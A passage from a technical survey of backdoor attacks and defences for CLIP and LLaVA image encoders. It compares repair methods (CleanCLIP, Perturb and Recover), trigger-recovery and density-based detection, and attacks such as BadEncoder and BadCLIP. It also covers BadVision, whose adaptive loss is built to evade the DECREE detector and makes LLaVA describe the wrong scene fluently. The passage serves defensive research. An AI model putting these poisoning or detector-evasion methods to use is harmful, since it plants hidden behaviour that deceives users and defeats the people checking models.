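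A backdoor can arise without an attacker. Huang and colleagues found 798 similar pictures in Conceptual Captions, about 0.03% of the data, with the same caption, "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". Using a form of trigger inversion, they recovered a cake-like pattern that moved 92.4% of ImageNet test images to that caption in their own model, and 98.9% in a public OpenCLIP model trained on a larger dataset. The same search for an ordinary class, the great white shark, produced patterns that worked on only 45.4% and 13.1% of images. The comparison is slightly unfair because the cake search started from a picture of the cake and the shark searches started from random noise, but the difference is large.

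## Repairing a poisoned CLIP model, and attacks built to survive repair

Someone who has downloaded a CLIP model with a backdoor would usually rather repair it than train a new one. Fine-tuning takes two to three orders of magnitude less compute than training from scratch, according to Singh, Croce and Hein (2024) in *Perturb and Recover*. But fine-tuning with the ordinary CLIP loss on clean image-caption pairs, the obvious repair, fails almost completely. When Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023) tried it in *CleanCLIP* with 100,000 clean pairs, on a model that had learned a BadNets patch, the ASR fell only from 99.9% to 99.8%.

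The clean pairs don't contain the trigger, so training on them never penalizes the link between the patch and the target caption. The model also fits these pairs fairly well already, so the loss changes it little. A repair therefore has to disturb the model in a way that breaks the backdoor but preserves the match between ordinary pictures and their captions.

### CleanCLIP

The backdoor connects a pattern in images with a word in captions. Bansal and colleagues reasoned that training each encoder on its own kind of data would weaken that connection. For every image in a batch, they make a distorted copy with AutoAugment, a set of strong alterations such as rotations and colour changes. For every caption, they make a copy with some of the words changed. Let u_i and v_i be the embeddings of image i and caption i, as before, and let ũ_i and ṽ_i be the embeddings of the altered copies. The within-modality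 loss is

L_within = −(1/2N) · Σ_i { log [ exp(u_i · ũ_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(u_i · ũ_j / τ) ] + log [ exp(v_i · ṽ_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(v_i · ṽ_j / τ) ] }.

The first logarithm resembles SimCLR's loss, and the second does the same for text. CleanCLIP fine-tunes the model on

λ_1 · L_CLIP + λ_2 · L_within,

with both weights set to 1 by default.

To test the two terms, Bansal and colleagues trained CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image encoder on the 3 million pairs of Conceptual Captions. They poisoned 1,500 pairs (0.05%), with "banana" as the target. They then fine-tuned each model on 100,000 clean pairs with one term or both. Each cell gives zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, followed by the ASR:

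| Fine-tuning loss | BadNets patch | Blended noise | WaNet (warping) | Clean-label patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (poisoned model) | 19.1% / 99.9% | 18.3% / 99.5% | 18.8% / 99.2% | 19.3% / 83.6% |
| L_CLIP only | 18.5% / 99.8% | 17.8% / 99.0% | 17.9% / 98.0% | 18.4% / 70.1% |
| L_within only | 13.1% / 0.9% | 11.1% / 0.5% | 12.8% / 0.0% | 13.4% / 0.9% |
| both | 18.1% / 10.5% | 18.1% / 9.8% | 18.7% / 0.1% | 19.0% / 11.1% |

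Training with the within-modality loss alone removes the backdoor, but the model loses 30% to 40% of its accuracy. L_within never compares pictures with captions, so the two sets of embeddings drift apart and zero-shot classification gets worse. The drift also weakens the link between the trigger and "banana", which is part of the same alignment. L_CLIP keeps restoring the alignment using clean pairs, which teach the correct matches and don't contain the trigger.

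In a clean model, the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of an image and its triggered copy was 0.80. In the poisoned model it was 0.19, and CleanCLIP raised it to about 0.7. The repair also reduced the patch's ASR on a linear probe trained on the image embeddings, from 89.8% to 3.7%.

How much clean data the defender needs depends on the trigger. With 10,000 pairs, CleanCLIP cut the ASR to 5.9% for blended noise and 0.2% for warping, but only to 53.0% for the patch. With 50,000 pairs, the patch's ASR was still 50.3%. The triggers that people notice most easily were the hardest to remove. The source of the data also matters. Using 100,000 pairs from MS COCO, another captioned dataset, left the patch's ASR at 29.3% and lowered accuracy by about four points.

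The models in the table are weak classifiers because 3 million pairs is a small training set for CLIP. Bansal and colleagues therefore also planted a patch backdoor in OpenAI's CLIP by fine-tuning it on 500,000 pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned. The poisoned model had an accuracy of 58.4% and an ASR of 94.6%. CleanCLIP with 250,000 clean pairs reduced accuracy to 57% and ASR to 17%. This greatly weakened the backdoor, but it still worked on about one triggered image in six.

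A defender with a fixed list of classes can instead fine-tune the image encoder as an ordinary classifier, which is simpler but gives up zero-shot classification. When Bansal and colleagues did this with 50 clean labelled images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, the ASR was at most 0.2% and accuracy was about 41%. With five images per class, the ASR was zero but accuracy was below 13%, and they suspect that the encoder had forgotten much of what it had learned.

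### When pre-training already used the within-modality loss

Including L_within from the start of training does not reliably prevent a backdoor, even though it can remove one afterwards. When Bansal and colleagues tried this on poisoned data, the three attacks with false captions still had ASRs between 88% and 99%, although the clean-label attack failed, with an ASR of 0.01%.

Verma, Bhatt and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Backdoor Mitigation in Vision-Language Models Depends on the Pre-training Objective*, found that a model is harder to repair with CleanCLIP if it learned its backdoor under both CLIP's contrastive loss and a within-modality loss. This matters in practice because several successors to CLIP add the second loss to improve accuracy.

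They trained pairs of models on the same poisoned data, one with L_CLIP and the other with L_CLIP plus L_within. The datasets had 3 million and 6 million image-text pairs, of which 0.05% were poisoned. They then ran CleanCLIP on 100,000 clean pairs for 20 epochs, trying up to 14 learning rates. They counted a repair as successful if the ASR was 5% or less, and looked for the most accurate model that met this condition. The table gives the relative change in accuracy from the poisoned model to the best repaired one.

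| Poisoned model | Trained with L_CLIP | Trained with L_CLIP + L_within |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, from scratch, 3 million pairs | +3% | −17% |
| ResNet-50, from scratch, 6 million pairs | +1% | −45% |
| OpenAI's CLIP, poisoned by fine-tuning | −17% | −33% |
| Vision transformer, 6 million pairs | −30% | −41% |
| Clean-label patch, from scratch | +10% | −16% |

On 6 million pairs, for instance, both ResNet-50 models started with almost 24% accuracy. After repair, the first had 24.0% and the second 13.1%.

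All five comparisons agree, which is good support for the claim. The third is particularly useful because both models started from the same OpenAI weights and differed only in the loss used when they learned the trigger. The within-modality loss evidently doesn't have to be present throughout pre-training.

The size of the effect is less certain. When training with both losses, Verma and colleagues used batches of 128 pairs instead of 256. This changes the number of wrong matches in the denominator and the number of updates per epoch, so some of the difference may come from the batch size. They also chose models with similar starting accuracies, although training with both losses could reach a higher accuracy. The pre-training loss is not the only factor, since the vision transformer lost 30% of its accuracy even when trained with L_CLIP alone.

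One explanation is that a model which has already minimised L_within gets little new information from it during repair. Verma and colleagues tested this by adding a third loss to CleanCLIP, one the model hadn't been trained on. This loss trained the image encoder to predict a group label for each picture. The labels came either from clustering the model's own embeddings or from SigLIP, a much stronger model with 83% ImageNet accuracy. Neither version removed the backdoor without a large drop in accuracy, so adding a new loss isn't sufficient.

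Another possible explanation is that CLIP learns the trigger from L_within as it would from image-only contrastive training, because the patch often survives the distortion and recognising it helps match the picture with its copy. The trigger would then lower the loss both by predicting the caption and by identifying the picture. Nobody has tested whether this explains the backdoor's durability.

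A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the ASR, so they would also have trouble knowing when to stop the repair. With models trained on L_CLIP alone, accuracy stayed high and the ASR settled at a low level, so the last version was a safe choice. With the other models, the best version came partway through the repair, and further training could lower accuracy and raise the ASR again.

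The repair data must be very clean. Verma and colleagues added five poisoned pairs to the 100,000 clean ones, a tenth of the original poisoning rate. Models trained with L_CLIP that kept their accuracy then had ASRs of around 30% to 50%. Of the models trained with both losses, the one trained on the 6-million-pair dataset lost about 80% of its accuracy before its ASR fell below 5%. The ASR of the one trained on the smaller dataset never fell below 90%.

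### Stripes, triangles and watermarks

An attacker doesn't need to influence the pre-training loss to get past CleanCLIP. Singh and colleagues did it by changing the picture used as a trigger. Earlier tests had used random noise, either in a small patch or spread faintly over the image. They replaced it with regular patterns:

- a 16 × 16 pixel patch of coloured stripes, each one pixel wide
- the same kind of stripes over the whole image, with a weight of only 3%
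- faint triangles over the whole image
- the word "Watermarked" in red, half transparent

They planted each trigger in OpenAI's CLIP by fine-tuning it on about 400,000 pairs, including 2,000 poisoned ones (0.5%), and then repaired the model with 250,000 clean pairs. The attacker in these tests only contributes data and knows nothing about the model. CleanCLIP reduced the noise patch's attack success rate from 99.2% to 14.5%, but the striped patch's only from 99.8% to 62.3%.

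Singh and colleagues think that CleanCLIP removes triggers that resemble the distortions it trains on. When they added stripes to the distortions, the ASR of the full-image stripes after repair fell from 61.8% to 0.1%, while that of the watermark fell only from 42.4% to 34.6%. A defender would therefore have to guess the attacker's pattern in advance. The explanation fits stripes better than noise. Singh and colleagues suggest that noise is easy to remove because the distortions include it, but the standard AutoAugment operations, such as shearing, rotation and contrast changes, don't include noise.

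They also doubt that the within-modality loss removes the backdoor when the trigger is a regular pattern. When they raised the loss's weight, λ_2, to as much as 1,000 on the striped patch, the ASR stayed roughly constant and accuracy fell. Raising the learning rate did reduce the ASR. At a rate of 0.00001, the repaired model had an ASR of 89.1% and an accuracy of 55.5%. At three times that rate, it had an ASR of 16.8% and an accuracy of 49.8%. The larger steps moved the weights far enough from the poisoned model to damage the backdoor, along with some of the model's ability.

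This seems to contradict Bansal and colleagues, who found that raising λ_2 from 0.5 to 8 steadily lowered the ASR with little effect on accuracy. But they ran that test with blended noise. Both results can be right if L_within acts on some triggers and not others.

### Perturb and Recover

If moving away from the poisoned model is what breaks the backdoor, a repair can aim for that directly. The method in *Perturb and Recover*, PAR for short, keeps a frozen copy of the poisoned model and measures how far the embeddings have moved from it. For images, the average squared distance over a batch is

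S_image = (1/N) · Σ_i ‖ u_i − u_i′ ‖² = 2 − (2/N) · Σ_i u_i · u_i′,

where u_i′ is the frozen model's embedding of the same image. S_text is the corresponding distance for captions. The loss is

L_PAR = L_CLIP − ½ · ( [S_image if S_image ≤ κ] + [S_text if S_text ≤ κ] ).

A bracket counts as zero when its distance exceeds the threshold κ. At first, training pushes both encoders away from the poisoned model, and L_CLIP rises. Once the distances pass κ, only L_CLIP remains, and the model relearns the match between images and captions from clean data. If a distance falls below κ again, its penalty returns.

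Singh and colleagues set κ to 2.15, which corresponds to an average cosine similarity of about −0.08 between a picture's old and new embeddings, so the two are practically unrelated. Zero-shot classification still works because the image and caption encoders change together. Any classifier or other software trained on the old image embeddings would need retraining.

The table compares the two repairs on the ResNet-50 version of OpenAI's CLIP. BadCLIP, in the last row, uses a trigger computed with access to the model.

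| Trigger | ASR before repair | After CleanCLIP | After PAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise patch | 99.2% | 14.5% | 6.3% |
| Striped patch | 99.8% | 62.3% | 42.4% |
| Blended noise | 99.4% | 19.5% | 0.0% |
| Blended stripes | 95.6% | 61.8% | 0.1% |
| Blended triangles | 85.7% | 48.7% | 10.3% |
| Watermark text | 95.6% | 42.4% | 18.1% |
| WaNet | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| BadCLIP | 98.8% | 40.1% | 30.4% |

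Accuracy was between 56.9% and 58.6% before repair and about 53% to 54% after either method. PAR is better throughout, but it left a striped patch with an ASR of 42.4%, which is too high to call the model repaired. On a vision transformer (ViT-B/32), the same patch still had an ASR of 50.1% after PAR and 86.8% after CleanCLIP. A larger threshold lowers the ASR further but also reduces accuracy somewhat.

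Results also depend on the task, so a defender who checks only classification can overestimate how well a repair worked. After PAR, the vision transformer classified only 15.9% of images with triangles as bananas. But when Singh and colleagues used the same model to find captions for images, a banana caption appeared among the top five for 91.5% of the triggered images.

The new loss explains only part of the improvement. PAR also uses its own learning-rate schedule, and with CleanCLIP's schedule its ASR for blended stripes was 25.4% instead of 0.1%. It also uses two mild alterations of its own, added noise and small blanked-out squares. With the blanked-out squares alone, that ASR was 18.7%.

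The theory also has a gap, because the loss allows solutions that keep the backdoor intact. L_CLIP depends only on the dot products between image and caption embeddings. Reversing the sign of every embedding would leave those products unchanged, including the ones that link the trigger to "banana", while making the distance from the poisoned model as large as possible. Training evidently doesn't reach such solutions in these experiments.

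PAR needs about as much clean data as CleanCLIP. With 50,000 pairs instead of 250,000, the ASR was 76.8% for the striped patch but 13.4% for blended stripes. PAR still worked fairly well when 50 of the 250,000 pairs were poisoned, with an ASR of 10.7% for blended stripes.

A defender without trusted data can generate some. Singh and colleagues repaired the vision transformer with 250,000 artificial pairs, using images from a text-to-image model. The striped patch's ASR fell to 15.9%, lower than with real data, and to 3.7% with 500,000 artificial pairs. Accuracy was also lower, at 50.0% and 48.0% respectively, compared with 54.4% with real data. Some of the lower ASR may be because the repair changed the model more, as with CleanCLIP's higher learning rates.

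Applying PAR to a clean CLIP model lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 59.6% to 54.3%, so repairing every downloaded model as a precaution would make the unpoisoned ones less accurate.

### BadCLIP: a trigger fitted to the model

A stronger attacker can look inside the model and compute a trigger that clean fine-tuning is unlikely to remove. Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) do this in *BadCLIP*. (An attack on learned CLIP prompts has the same name.) They start from a clean CLIP model and optimise a small patch Δ using two reference points: the embedding v_t of text about the target, and the embedding u_t of real pictures of the target. In simplified form, the search looks for the patch that maximises the average over many images x of

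cos( u(x ⊕ Δ), v_t ) + λ · cos( u(x ⊕ Δ), u_t ),

where x ⊕ Δ is the image with the patch added and λ sets the balance between the two terms.

The first term finds a pattern that the clean model already weakly associates with bananas. Poisoning then has to change the weights only slightly, which leaves less for a detector or a repair method to find. Narcissus uses a similar idea against classifiers. The second term moves triggered images towards real pictures of bananas. Ordinary poisoning puts triggered images near banana captions but in a region of their own, which clean training can alter without affecting anything else. If they lie among real banana images, clean training on bananas helps keep that region in place. According to Singh and colleagues, the attack also uses similarity to the target text to select images near the decision boundary, and tries to keep the model's parameters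 close to their original values during poisoning.

How well BadCLIP survives depends heavily on how carefully the defender tunes the repair. In Liang, Zhu and colleagues' test, the ASR was still 89.6% after CleanCLIP, with an accuracy of 54.0%. Singh and colleagues applied CleanCLIP to the same kind of model with settings they had chosen on a different trigger, and got an ASR of 40.1%, less than half as high, with almost the same accuracy (53.8%). PAR reduced the ASR to 30.4%.

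An attack also didn't need an optimised trigger to survive repair. The striped patch, which can be drawn without access to the model, had a higher ASR than BadCLIP after both repairs. The difference was much larger on the vision transformer, where CleanCLIP left BadCLIP with an ASR of 19.6% and the stripes with 86.8%. This comparison is a little unfair to BadCLIP, because Singh and colleagues optimised BadCLIP's patch with the original code but planted it with their own training procedure. In BadCLIP, the attacker controls the training too.

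### BadCLIP++

*BadCLIP++* (2026) treats persistence as a problem to solve during poisoning. It makes the attack harder to notice with a small trigger that resembles a QR code and by choosing images to poison that already fit the target. To make the backdoor last, it adds terms to the training loss. Two of them concern the embeddings of triggered images. If c is the centre of these embeddings and c_t the centre of the target's, the terms in essence reduce

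average of ‖ u(x′) − c ‖² and ‖ c − c_t ‖².

The first draws the triggered images into a tight group, and the second moves that group towards the target. A further term is based on elastic weight consolidation, a technique for learning a new task without forgetting an old one. Its standard form is

Σ_k F_k · (θ_k − θ_k⁰)²,

where θ_k⁰ is a weight's earlier value and F_k estimates how much the model's existing behaviour depends on it. The penalty keeps important weights in place and makes the training use the less important ones.

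The theoretical claim in *BadCLIP++* is that the gradients for clean fine-tuning and for the backdoor point in similar directions. A short calculation shows why that would help an attacker. If a defender takes one small step of size η along the clean gradient g_clean, the loss on triggered images changes by about

−η · ( g_clean · g_backdoor ).

The repair works only if the dot product of the two gradients is negative. If the gradients are at right angles, the step has no effect on the backdoor. If they point in similar directions, the dot product is positive, so clean training lowers the backdoor's loss and strengthens it.

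*BadCLIP++* reports a near-perfect ASR at a poisoning rate of 0.3%, with no loss of clean accuracy, across five architectures and nineteen defences. This is the strongest claim of persistence so far, but it rests on the attackers' own measurements. The gap between the 89.6% and 40.1% figures for the first BadCLIP is a reason to wait for results with defences tuned by someone else. The gradient argument concerns clean fine-tuning and doesn't obviously extend to PAR, whose loss has an extra term that pushes the model away from its poisoned state.

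### Recovering the trigger first

CleanCLIP and PAR both try to remove a backdoor without knowing the trigger that activates it. For classifiers, Neural Cleanse reconstructs the trigger by running one search for each class, and the defender can then train against it directly. CLIP has no fixed list of classes to search, since any sentence could be the target.

*InverTune* (2025) repairs a poisoned CLIP model in three stages. It first uses adversarial perturbations to identify the backdoor's likely target. A backdoor gives the model a shortcut to one answer, so small changes computed to mislead the model should produce that answer unusually often. A gradient-based search then reconstructs a trigger for that target. Finally, the method fine-tunes the model using its internal activations, so that the repair can concentrate on the parts that respond to the trigger.

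Its success depends on the first two stages, because if the search picks the wrong target, the last stage will train against a harmless pattern. An attack like BadCLIP could make this mistake more likely. Its trigger resembles natural features of the target class, such as banana, and a clean model will also respond to a pattern with banana-like features.

*CLIP-Inspector* (2026) covers the case where there are few possible targets. The defender receives a prompt-tuned CLIP model, which has been adapted to a particular set of classes by learning the prompts instead of writing them by hand. The method reconstructs a perturbation δ_c for each class c, gives each class an anomaly score and picks the most suspicious class, ĉ. The defender then adds δ_ĉ to clean images, keeps their correct labels y, and fine-tunes the model on the pairs (x + δ_ĉ, y). This reduced the ASR to below 10%. The result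 suggests that the reconstructed pattern works much like the real trigger, since training against an unrelated pattern would have had little effect on the backdoor.

*CLIP-Inspector* needs full access to the model and a small set of clean images labelled for the task at hand, while CleanCLIP and PAR need at least tens of thousands of image-caption pairs, which can be on any subject.

### Finding poisoned pairs by local density

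A developer who still has the training data can try to remove the poisoned pairs and retrain. Bansal and colleagues adapted Anti-Backdoor Learning for this purpose. They used a clean CLIP model, which has not learned to link the trigger with the target, to help identify suspicious pairs. The method found 64.7% of the pairs with a BadNets patch and 54.3% of those with blended noise, but the ASR was still above 99% for both after it tried to unlearn them. The method found only three of the 1,500 clean-label pairs, because their captions correctly describe the images.

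Huang and colleagues, who discovered the birthday-cake backdoor, use the position of the embeddings instead. They found that poisoned images in CLIP have unusually sparse neighbourhoods, which standard methods for finding outliers can detect. One of these, the simplified local outlier factor, compares how isolated a point is with how isolated its neighbours are. Let d_k(x) be the distance from x to its k-th nearest neighbour. The score is

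SLOF(x) = average of d_k(x) / d_k(o) over the k nearest neighbours o of x.

An image in an evenly filled region scores about 1. An image scores 2 if its k-th neighbour is at a distance of 1.2 while its neighbours have their own k-th neighbours at 0.6. Huang and colleagues report that their method can filter all of Conceptual Captions in 15 minutes on four A100 GPUs. The defender first needs an encoder trained on the suspect data, because the method works only if the poison has already shaped the embeddings, and then has to train a new model on the filtered data.

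Poisoned images can form a tight group and still have sparse neighbourhoods if poison is rare among the images used for comparison. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a random sample of 10,000 images contains about one poisoned image, so nearly all of that image's nearest neighbours are clean and far away. If the sample contained more than k poisoned images, they would become one another's neighbours and their scores would fall.

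Local density fails against SSLBackdoor and CTRL, whose poisoned images blend in with the target class. The difference comes partly from the loss, since CLIP's loss pulls triggered images towards captions about the target rather than photographs of it. In Bansal and colleagues' poisoned model, clean banana images lay among the other clean images and had an average cosine similarity of only 0.25 to triggered images, which supports this explanation.

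The attacker's choice of images also contributes. SSLBackdoor and CTRL poison only pictures of the target class, which still share features with clean pictures of that class, whereas the false-caption attack poisons pictures of many different things, which don't share such features with pictures of bananas.

An attacker who controls the training can try to close this gap. The second term in BadCLIP's search and the aligning of centres in BadCLIP++ both move triggered images towards real pictures of the target, which would bring CLIP closer to the image-only case. A density-based filter therefore suits a developer who collects pairs from the web better than someone checking a model that an attacker has trained. The person checking the model usually has no poisoned pairs to filter anyway.

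## Corrupting the image encoder itself: from BadEncoder to LLaVA

An attacker who publishes a finished encoder can write their own loss, whereas one who poisons web data has to work through whatever loss the victim uses. The attacker fine-tunes a good public encoder with a loss that moves triggered images toward embeddings they choose, then uploads the result. Whether the encoder originally learned from captions, pairs of views or masked images matters much less, because the attack never uses the original loss.

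### BadEncoder

Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *BadEncoder*, wrote a loss of this kind that later attacks build on. The attacker needs a clean encoder f, some unlabelled pictures, and a reference picture r of the target, such as a photograph of a truck from the internet. The backdoored encoder f′ starts as a copy of f. Let x ⊕ Δ be an image with the trigger added and s the cosine similarity of two embeddings. The attacker minimises

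L = L_trigger + λ_1 · L_reference + λ_2 · L_clean, where

- L_trigger = − average of s( f′(x ⊕ Δ), f′(r) )
- L_reference = − s( f′(r), f(r) )
- L_clean = − average of s( f′(x), f(x) )

and the averages run over the unlabelled pictures.

L_trigger pulls the embedding of every triggered image towards the truck's. Both embeddings come from f′, so training could also lower this term by moving the truck's embedding towards those of the triggered images, and a classifier might then recognise neither as a truck. L_reference prevents this by keeping the truck's embedding where it was originally. L_clean does the same for ordinary images. Without it, a useless encoder that gave every image the truck's original embedding would minimise the other two terms.

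Jia and colleagues removed the terms one at a time. They used a ResNet-18 encoder trained with SimCLR on CIFAR-10, then trained a classifier on its embeddings of images from STL-10, another ten-class photo dataset. With the clean encoder, this classifier was 76.1% accurate.

| Term removed | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| none | 76.2% | 99.7% |
| L_trigger | 76.5% | 9.5% |
| L_reference | 75.9% | 59.2% |
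| L_clean | 50.1% | 9.1% |

Removing L_clean also ruins the attack, because the less accurate classifier no longer recognises the reference truck.

The same loss works on much larger encoders. The table shows the results for German traffic signs. The target was a priority sign in the first three rows and a stop sign in the last. The trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner.

| Encoder and classifier | Accuracy, clean encoder | Accuracy, backdoored encoder | ASR, clean encoder | ASR, backdoored encoder |
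|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR on CIFAR-10, trained classifier | 81.8% | 82.3% | 2.8% | 98.6% |
| Google's SimCLR on ImageNet, trained classifier | 76.5% | 78.4% | 5.5% | 98.9% |
| OpenAI's CLIP, trained classifier | 82.4% | 82.1% | 5.4% | 99.3% |
| OpenAI's CLIP, zero-shot | 29.8% | 29.8% | 2.0% | 99.8% |

Jia and colleagues attacked CLIP using CIFAR-10 photographs as the unlabelled pictures, so the attacker needs none of CLIP's own training data. A single encoder can also carry several backdoors. When each of three tasks had a differently coloured square as its trigger, the ASR was 93.4% on traffic signs and 100% on the other two.

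The attacker still chooses a picture rather than a label, and the attack succeeds if the victim's classifier labels that picture as the attacker expects. When Jia and colleagues tried three trucks as the reference, the attack success rates were 99.7%, 11.6% and 0.2%, because the classifier mislabelled the second and third trucks. An attacker can't check this in advance, but can use several references. With all three trucks, the success rate was 99.2%.

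### DECREE: trigger inversion without labels

Neural Cleanse looks for a small pattern that makes a classifier assign images from every other class to one class, so a defender could run it on a classifier built on the suspect encoder. Jia and colleagues did this for three tasks and got anomaly scores between 1.25 and 1.94, all below the threshold of 2. Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) ran a similar experiment in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* and got a score of 2.18 when the classifier's task was the one the attacker had targeted, but 1.23 and 1.49 when it was not. At best, then, the defender has to guess the attacker's task. In zero-shot classification, there is no trained classifier to scan.

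Their method, DECREE, examines the encoder directly. L_trigger moves all triggered images towards one picture, which also moves them towards one another, and DECREE relies on this side effect. Feng and colleagues measured the average cosine similarity among 1,024 random CIFAR-10 images. Adding the trigger raised it from 0.22 to 0.29 in a clean encoder and from 0.24 to 0.99 in a backdoored one.

DECREE therefore searches for a small pattern that makes unrelated images look alike to the encoder. It alters each image x to x′ with a mask M and a pattern Δ, as Neural Cleanse does. The search is to

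minimise the sum of M's values, subject to: average of s( f′(x_i′), f′(x_j′) ) over pairs of images > 0.99.

The constraint replaces the target label, so one search is enough for the whole encoder. (Feng and colleagues print the mask the other way round, with 1 for a pixel that stays unchanged. Minimising it as written would enlarge the trigger, which can't be what they intended.)

The score, called the PL¹-norm, is the mask's total divided by the largest total possible, or roughly the share of the picture that the pattern replaces. DECREE flags an encoder if the score is below 0.1. On a 224 × 224 image, that is about 5,000 fully replaced pixels, twice the 2,500 covered by the 50 × 50 square that Jia and colleagues used on images of this size.

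Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 444 encoders trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet or CLIP's data. It flagged 330 of the 333 backdoored encoders and two of the 111 clean ones. The three it missed were CLIP encoders in which the attacker had used captions as the target. Different captions have slightly different embeddings, so the triggered images are less tightly grouped. Scanning a small encoder took 15 to 20 seconds, and DECREE still worked with images from a different dataset than the one the encoder was trained on.

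An attacker who knows about DECREE can add a loss term that pushes the embeddings of triggered images apart. In the one test of this, DECREE's score rose to 0.14, high enough to escape detection, but the ASR fell from 99.9% to 69.9%. The added term conflicts with the attack's original objective, which makes triggered images resemble the target and therefore one another.

Feng and colleagues designed DECREE to detect backdoors triggered by a fixed patch that works on any image, and report that it may miss SSLBackdoor and triggers spread over the whole image, such as CTRL's. Its good results come from tests on BadEncoder and similar attacks, which predate DECREE and so weren't designed to evade it.

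### BadVision: choosing what LLaVA sees

A classifier needs only enough information from an encoder to pick a label. LLaVA-1.5 receives 576 patch vectors of 1,024 numbers each and uses them to describe colours, positions and backgrounds. An attacker has to change most of those numbers to control its answers in detail.

In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, Liu and Zhang (2025) tried BadEncoder on LLaVA's encoder, a CLIP vision transformer, and it failed. The ASR was about 2%, and the model lost its ability to describe ordinary pictures, with its COCO caption score falling from 91.2 to 3.5 on images without the trigger. They suspect that this encoder lacks the capacity to learn the backdoor while keeping its normal behaviour. Poor settings for BadEncoder could also explain the result.

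BadEncoder did work on EVA, the encoder of the vision-language model MiniGPT-4, with ASRs of 99% to 100%. Liu and Zhang class EVA as a masked autoencoder, so masked training gives little protection once the attacker can replace the loss. When Saha and colleagues poisoned the data of a masked autoencoder instead, the ASR was under 2%.

Their own attack, **BadVision**, makes two main changes. The trigger is a faint pattern over the whole image, which alters each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. And before touching the encoder, the attacker optimises this pattern on the clean encoder f to maximise

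average of s( f(x + Δ), f(x_t) ),

where x_t is the picture the attacker wants the model to see. BadCLIP uses the same trick of fitting the trigger to the model first. The pattern alone raises the similarity to the target from about 0.29 to 0.56 in CLIP, and the encoder then has less to learn.

The attacker next fixes the pattern and trains the encoder on

L = L_target + λ_1 · L_clean + λ_2 · L_focus.

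L_target is the negative average of s( f′(x + Δ), f(x_t) ). It resembles BadEncoder's L_trigger, but the target embedding comes from the clean encoder and stays fixed, so the attack doesn't need L_reference. L_clean is the same as before.

L_focus is there to defeat DECREE. During training, the attacker repeatedly runs a search much like DECREE's for a pattern δ that makes images cluster, with a penalty for resembling the real trigger. The loss then requires the backdoored encoder to treat images with δ as the clean encoder would:

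L_focus = − average of s( f′(x + δ), f(x + δ) ).

This is adversarial training against the detector. The encoder learns to respond to Δ and to ignore other patterns a search might find.

### How a shifted embedding becomes false text

LLaVA's language model receives an image only as the encoder's patch features, converted by the projector. If the trigger gives a photograph of a bus nearly the same features as a painting, every token in the response has nearly the same probability as it would for the painting. The language model works normally but describes the painting instead of the bus. In one of Liu and Zhang's examples, the target is the Mona Lisa, and LLaVA describes images of a bus, an aeroplane and two men practising martial arts as a painting of a smiling woman in a museum.

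The attacker can therefore choose the scene that LLaVA describes but not the exact wording of its answers. Unlike an attack that trains the model to output one fixed phrase, this one produces false answers that fit each question and stay consistent over a conversation, since they all draw on the same features. In another example, the image shows a red van and other cars stopped at a red light. When the trigger is added and LLaVA is asked whether to keep driving, it answers yes and gives as its reason that the picture shows a tree-lined road. When asked about turning left, it answers that the road is clear.

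Liu and Zhang also built an untargeted version, which only has to stop the model from recognising the image. It needs no target picture, and the loss becomes

average of s( f′(x + Δ), f′(x) ) + λ_3 · average of s( f′(x_i + Δ), f′(x_j + Δ) ) + λ_4 · L_clean.

Training lowers the similarity between a triggered image and its clean original, and also the similarity between different triggered images. DECREE's adaptive attacker also wanted this second effect. Here the attacker gives up nothing to get it, because the triggered images have no shared target embedding.

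The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5 with seven billion parameters. The caption scores are CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches ones that people wrote for the same picture. The other two rows show question-answering accuracy.

| Benchmark | Clean encoder | Targeted, no trigger | Targeted, trigger | Untargeted, no trigger | Untargeted, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions | 91.2 | 86.6 | 1.6 | 95.6 | 2.4 |
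| Flickr30k captions | 71.8 | 67.1 | 0.6 | 74.5 | 1.3 |
| VizWiz captions | 83.2 | 79.3 | 1.8 | 83.4 | 0.4 |
| GQA questions | 62.3% | 61.7% | 34.4% | 62.4% | 0.3% |
| VQAv2 questions | 78.5% | 78.4% | 35.1% | 77.6% | 0.5% |

The target in the targeted attack was a cat on a rug, and Liu and Zhang counted the attack as successful when the caption mentioned it. The ASR was 100% on images from all five datasets, compared with 10% to 53% for the optimised pattern on a clean encoder. For MiniGPT-4, the ASR was 98% or 99%.

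Much of the reason the untargeted attack looks far more damaging than the targeted one on questions is the scoring. More than a third of the questions have yes-or-no answers. When the targeted attack makes LLaVA treat the image as a cat, it still answers these questions with yes or no and gets 54% of them right, about the same as guessing. Its accuracy on open questions is 14.7%. Under the untargeted attack, LLaVA often produces fragments such as "The word", which are wrong for any question. The fluent description of a cat may be the worse failure for someone who relies on the model, because it gives no visible sign of an error.

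On images without the trigger, the targeted encoder loses four to five points on captions, while the untargeted one loses almost nothing. A user would notice the targeted encoder's loss only by comparing it with the original encoder.

### Why DECREE misses it

DECREE gave the targeted CLIP encoder a score of 0.220, almost the same as the clean encoder's 0.223. The backdoored EVA encoder scored 0.498 and the untargeted CLIP encoder 0.157. DECREE flags encoders that score below 0.1, so it flagged none of these. A higher threshold might catch the untargeted encoder, but it would not catch the targeted CLIP encoder without also flagging the clean one.

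The trigger's size doesn't explain the failure, because DECREE can represent a faint pattern that covers the whole picture, like BadVision's. A mask with a value of 0.03 at every pixel has a score of only 0.03. Liu and Zhang's ablation confirms this. With the optimised trigger but without L_focus, the score was 0.051, and DECREE would have flagged the encoder. Training against random patterns raised the score only to 0.093.

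The ablation's scores for a trigger that wasn't optimised are also puzzling. They are printed as 0.181 without L_focus and 0.072 with it, so the term meant to hide the backdoor appears to make it easier to detect. Liu and Zhang write that L_focus provides stealth by itself, which suggests that the two values may be in the wrong rows.

BadVision's faint trigger pattern is easier to destroy than BadEncoder's white square. Liu and Zhang found that the changes an image undergoes as it spreads online can destroy the pattern and stop the backdoor from activating.

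### When the victim also trains the encoder

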